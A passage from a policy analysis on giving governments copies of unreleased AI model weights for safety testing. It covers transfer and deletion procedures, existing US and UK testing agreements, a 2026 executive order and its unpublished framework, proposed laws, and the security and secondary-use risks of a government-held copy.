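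1. The two sides sign an agreement on who may use the weights, for what purpose and for how long.
2. The developer records a hash of the files, encrypts them and copies them to a drive.
3. A courier takes the drive to the facility, or the developer sends the files over a dedicated link. The example model would take 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, so a link saves little time over a courier in the same country.
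4. The developer sends the decryption key separately, so that a thief would need both.
5. Government staff check the hash, scan the files on a separate computer and load them onto the isolated network.
6. The evaluators run their tests, and a reviewer decides which results may leave the network.
7. Staff delete the weights and destroy the drive and the key.

The scan matters because weight files in some older formats can run a program when someone opens them. A developer can avoid this by using a format that holds only numbers.

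An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so the facility has to bring in everything the model needs to run. A model with a new design may need software that the developer has not yet published. If a component is missing, staff have to import it through the same checks. On a classified network, the developer's engineers cannot log in to help unless they have clearances, which usually take months to get. The developer and the facility should therefore rehearse with an earlier open-weight model before the 30 days begin.

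Classification can also keep test results from the developer. Tests that use classified questions may produce classified answers, and a developer without cleared staff might learn only that its model exceeded some limit. That could be enough to stop a release, but it gives the developer little help in fixing the model. The agreement should set a deadline for the government to produce a summary that uncleared engineers can read.

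The developer could keep half of the decryption key, so that the facility cannot load the model without its help. But once the model was running, an administrator could copy the decrypted weights from memory. An enclave would make copying them harder, though the government would have the physical access that attacks like TEE.fail require.

The developer also cannot confirm that the government deleted everything, and has to trust a signed statement that it did. Destroying the key makes encrypted copies unreadable, but an unencrypted backup or a version that evaluators retrained and saved elsewhere would still be usable.

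Deletion matters most for helpful-only and specially trained versions, and for every version if the developer cancels the release. A good agreement would set a deletion date for each version and a much earlier date that applies if the release is cancelled. Evaluators may have good reasons to keep an altered version, such as repeating a disputed test, but they can often keep just the training data and recreate the model from the public weights.

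### Los Alamos and the nuclear tests

OpenAI has already put a leading model on a classified government machine. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move it to a classified network. By late August, Venado was on the classified network and running o3 on its own Nvidia chips (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the project and that researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the model.

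The model ran on Venado's own chips, so the weights must have been on the machine in some form. The case shows that a company will sometimes place closely guarded weights in a government facility. But the laboratories wanted o3 for research, not to decide whether OpenAI should release it, and customers had been using it since April. The project also took seven months from announcement to launch, partly because the laboratory had to move a supercomputer. A facility that began preparing on day 1 of the example model's 30 days would almost certainly finish too late.

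Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, is closer to safety testing. It began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model that Anthropic had released the month before. The NNSA wanted to know whether the model could reveal information useful for building nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not judge this alone, because the people who know which answers are dangerous cannot share that knowledge with a company's staff. WIRED reported in October 2025 that Anthropic had made Claude available for the tests in a top-secret environment on Amazon's cloud for classified work.

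The two organisations then built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the classifier was right 96% of the time in early tests. So a government can turn secret knowledge into something a company can use, at least when both have more than a year to work on it. The tests did not require the NNSA to own a copy of the weights, and they did not delay a release.

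### What the testing agreements cover

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated earlier partnerships. The Decoder reported that CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

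NIST writes that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none, and that evaluators from across the government may take part. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This doesn't establish that CAISI holds any developer's weights, because a company could provide a helpful-only version through an account, and a classified test could run in a government-only cloud, as the nuclear tests did.

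Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary cooperation. The British government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is not legally binding, and it provides for closer sharing of technical information but not for copies of weights. The public record on both institutes is good evidence that companies will let governments test unreleased models, but only weak evidence that they will hand over the weights.

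### What Executive Order 14409 says

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order set the same deadline for creating a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

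The order requires "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", along with rules on use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. It never mentions weights, so either an account on the model or a copy of it would satisfy the order. It sets no deadline for deleting a model. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that wanted to hold the government to a deletion date would need a separate contract.

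The measuring process covers only hacking, so a model could be very good at helping someone make a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss covered both.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. If the government took all 30 days to review the example model, it would finish on the planned release date. Giving trusted partners two weeks to repair their systems, about as long as Z.ai waited with GLM-5.3, would delay the release to day 44.

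The order may also affect other evaluators. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to get the framework published, the non-profit Protect Democracy describes the 30 days as exclusive access before anyone else receives the model. On that reading, a private evaluator or Britain's institute would have to wait until the 30 days ended. The word "exclusive" does not appear in the order, so developers may be able to treat evaluators differently from trusted partners. It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*.

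The order bars the government from using this part to create a mandatory licence, but developers may still hesitate to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued the export directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Protect Democracy alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that access to one of the models returned at first only for partners the government had chosen. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The directive used a different legal power, but it showed developers that the government could restrict their models without their consent.

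### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework in early August 2026 and showed it to selected companies on 4 August. It did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

Those people told Axios that the framework limits which employees may use the models, calls for storing them in high-security environments, and requires detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) has the fullest account. The call for secure storage suggests that the government expects to receive copies, since it wouldn't need to store models it used through an account. But this is a reporter's summary of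 what unnamed people remembered, and a government-only cloud would also fit the description.

Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 documents it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government argued partly that disclosure could damage national security. According to Protect Democracy, a White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

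The list of withheld documents includes 28 messages, dated from 25 June to 17 September, in which the government told AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The government was therefore already approving early users, but the list does not show how it tested any model or on whose machines.

Secrecy makes it hard for developers outside the meetings to prepare. They cannot compare the government's storage rules with their own, and their lawyers cannot check what happens to a model after the 30 days. Developers of open models had less chance than most to learn these details because officials largely left them out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

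### Whether the framework covers open-weight models

Three people familiar with the August framework confirmed that it exempted open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios' sources said that the framework defined a covered model as a closed one and did not restrict open models after their release.

At the 4 August meeting, officials told companies that they might add open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). About a week later, WIRED reported that they almost certainly would. According to 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of the WIRED report, an official said that open models would come under the framework once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the White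 House expected them to do so within months.

The same summary describes a dilemma for the officials. If only closed models could pass a government test, companies might avoid unapproved open models even if they were cheaper. But a test lasting up to 30 days could slow the American developers the government wants to encourage. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) notes that banks and payment firms like open models because they can run them privately, so official approval could matter to a large market.

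The White House has not publicly announced the change, and the exemption still appears to be in place as of early December 2026. The documents the government listed in October include only the July version of the framework. This is weak evidence that no later version exists, because Protect Democracy asked specifically for the text that officials completed by 1 August.

Open models may already have reached the level the official described. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models in early December, or level with those of early September. The two models the official named for comparison were both older than that. But the estimate is based on general test scores, while the government's threshold concerns hacking ability, which Moonshot says it deliberately weakened in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

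Reflection, an American startup backed by Nvidia, could soon face the question of whether to give its weights to a government facility before release. It was preparing an open-weight model in October and had discussed the release with people in Washington. Olson (2026) reports in *Nvidia-backed startup Reflection is set to shake up AI race* that the model would probably match the top Chinese open models but lag behind the best closed ones at first.

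### Laws that could compel access

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced model and hand over materials on request. The bill lists code, training data and weights among the materials that could be requested. A developer that broke these rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

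The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which could exclude the example model. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is:

6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. If the example model used 40 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, training would take 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 7% of the threshold. If it used all of its parameters, training would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and the bill would apply.

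In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate them. It can do so to check whether a developer has followed the law when the documents it requested are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state its reasons and set a deadline, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

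Article 92 doesn't mention weights either. The Commission could argue that a copy of the weights is an appropriate technical means, but a developer could reply that an API or a supervised visit would be enough. The article is mainly for policing models already on the market, and by then the Commission can download an open-weight model without permission. For such a model, it would need its legal power to get what the developer had kept back, such as a helpful-only version or the training code. The EU's Code of Practice does more before a release, through its rules on outside evaluators.

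| | Compulsory? | When it applies | What the government can get | Are weights named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | "Access" | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | Before deployment | Code, training data, weights and other materials | Yes |
| Article 92 | Yes | Mainly after release | An API or other technical means, including source code | No |

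### Reasons to hand over a copy

The best argument for transferring weights to a government is that some tests are classified. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into a copy of a military network, or fill in a missing step in a weapon design, cannot put the material on a company's ordinary servers. A double-blind evaluation like the Singapore institute's would suit sensitive but unclassified material, but not classified material, because classification rules also restrict which machines may process it. For classified tests, a government needs either a copy of the weights or a cloud that it has approved for classified work.

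Having a copy of the weights also saves time, because evaluators can follow up a strange result the same day. They can have the model attack a simulated network without first agreeing on tools with the developer, though tests that need the live internet are still difficult.

Government evaluators with a copy of the weights also rely less on the developer's goodwill. METR had to ask OpenAI's staff for records and agree to limits on what it could investigate. A government with its own copy can choose its own questions and repeat its tests without telling the developer. The developer could still send the wrong version, but if the weights are later released openly, comparing hashes would reveal this.

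A government evaluator that is independent of the developer may still lack outside checks on its own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and are funded by the government rather than by AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

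The proposal would add a useful check, but it acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time. If the NSA also kept its own copy of the weights, the developer would have to trust two organisations with them.

### A second copy to defend

A government facility may protect weights better than the developer does, particularly if the developer is a small company. The transfer still adds risk because the developer keeps its own copy, so a thief has two targets. Suppose the example model has a 1% chance of leaking from the developer in 30 days and a 0.5% chance of leaking from the facility. The chance of a leak from at least one of them is about 1.5%. If the developer cancelled the release and the facility kept its copy for a year at the same monthly risk, the chance of a leak from the facility alone would rise to about 6%.

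A facility that tests several companies' models would be a more attractive target than any one of the companies, because one successful attack could yield several unreleased models. Foreign intelligence services already try to get into the agencies involved.

The agencies' record gives developers some reason to worry. In 2016 a CIA employee stole hacking tools from an isolated network. An internal CIA task force concluded the next year that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The middle of that range is many times the size of the example model. The task force found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published some of the material.

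The NSA lost control of hacking tools too. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in 2016, and the WannaCry attack in May 2017 used one to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The case is especially relevant because a stolen model that is good at hacking could do similar damage, and the NSA has a central role under the executive order.

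The Treasury, another of the agencies responsible for the framework, disclosed in December 2024 that Chinese state hackers had accessed some of its employees' workstations using a key they stole from a supplier of remote-support software. The Treasury said the hackers had obtained unclassified documents, so the breach is weak evidence about the security of classified networks. But it shows why the agreement should specify the exact network a model will run on, not only the agency that will receive it.

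None of these cases involved model weights, and some are about ten years old. Agencies have presumably tightened their controls since then. But the CIA case shows that an isolated network and cleared staff are not enough. The facility also needs the egress limits, device checks and logs that a developer would use for visiting evaluators. The logging rules in the August framework suggest that officials know this. A developer could ask for an independent inspection before sending the weights, though few governments would let a company choose the inspector.

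### What else a government might do with the model

A government that receives a model for testing may also want to use it, and in the United States this is partly the stated purpose. According to PBS, the White House said companies would share models to "strengthen the government's own cyber defenses". If a model can find security holes, agencies could use it to repair their own systems before the model is released.

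The same model could help the government carry out cyberattacks. The order has agencies assess how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA does both kinds of work. If its evaluators found an unknown flaw in widely used software while testing a model, the agency would have to choose between telling the software's maker and keeping the flaw secret to use in its own operations. A developer may not want a safety test of its model to give the NSA a flaw to exploit.

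Secondary use also gives the government an interest in the outcome of the test. Everyone gets the example model's abilities on day 30 if the developer publishes it, but if the developer cancels the release and the government keeps its copy, the government has a powerful tool that its rivals lack. Even honest evaluators could therefore be working for an agency that benefits from a finding of danger. The agreement can reduce this problem by restricting the test copy to testing and requiring a separate contract for any other use, as with the research project at Los Alamos. The order refers to rules on "use", which could include such a limit, but only people who have read the framework know whether they do.

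### Computing power and foreign developers

Full control is of little use without enough computing power. An institute with one server of eight B300 chips could run the example model and train adapters, but could not fully retrain it. The US government has large enough machines, since Venado was the nineteenth-fastest supercomputer in the world when it began running o3. But three laboratories share Venado for research, and evaluators working to a fixed release date would need guaranteed time on it. They would also need software adapted to its older chips.

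A developer could rent computing power to the government or lend it a server. The evaluators would then have to inspect hardware from the company they were testing before connecting it to a classified network, and the inspection could take up much of the month.

The greatest limitation for open-weight models is that the developers of the strongest ones are unlikely to take part. Olson writes that Chinese companies make almost all of the most powerful open-weight models. The White House's framework relies on voluntary cooperation and was never meant for companies from rival countries, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It is hard to imagine Moonshot or Z.ai sending unreleased weights to the NSA, or the Chinese government allowing it. American evaluators will therefore usually get those models only when they are publicly released.

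Sharing weights may be difficult even between friendly countries. An American developer might need an export licence to send unreleased weights to Britain's institute, as the June directive to Anthropic suggests. A European developer might doubt that a foreign intelligence agency would keep its promises in a crisis. In such cases, the government could send its evaluators to the developer or agree on an enclave in a third country. It could reserve its classified questions for models made in its own country.
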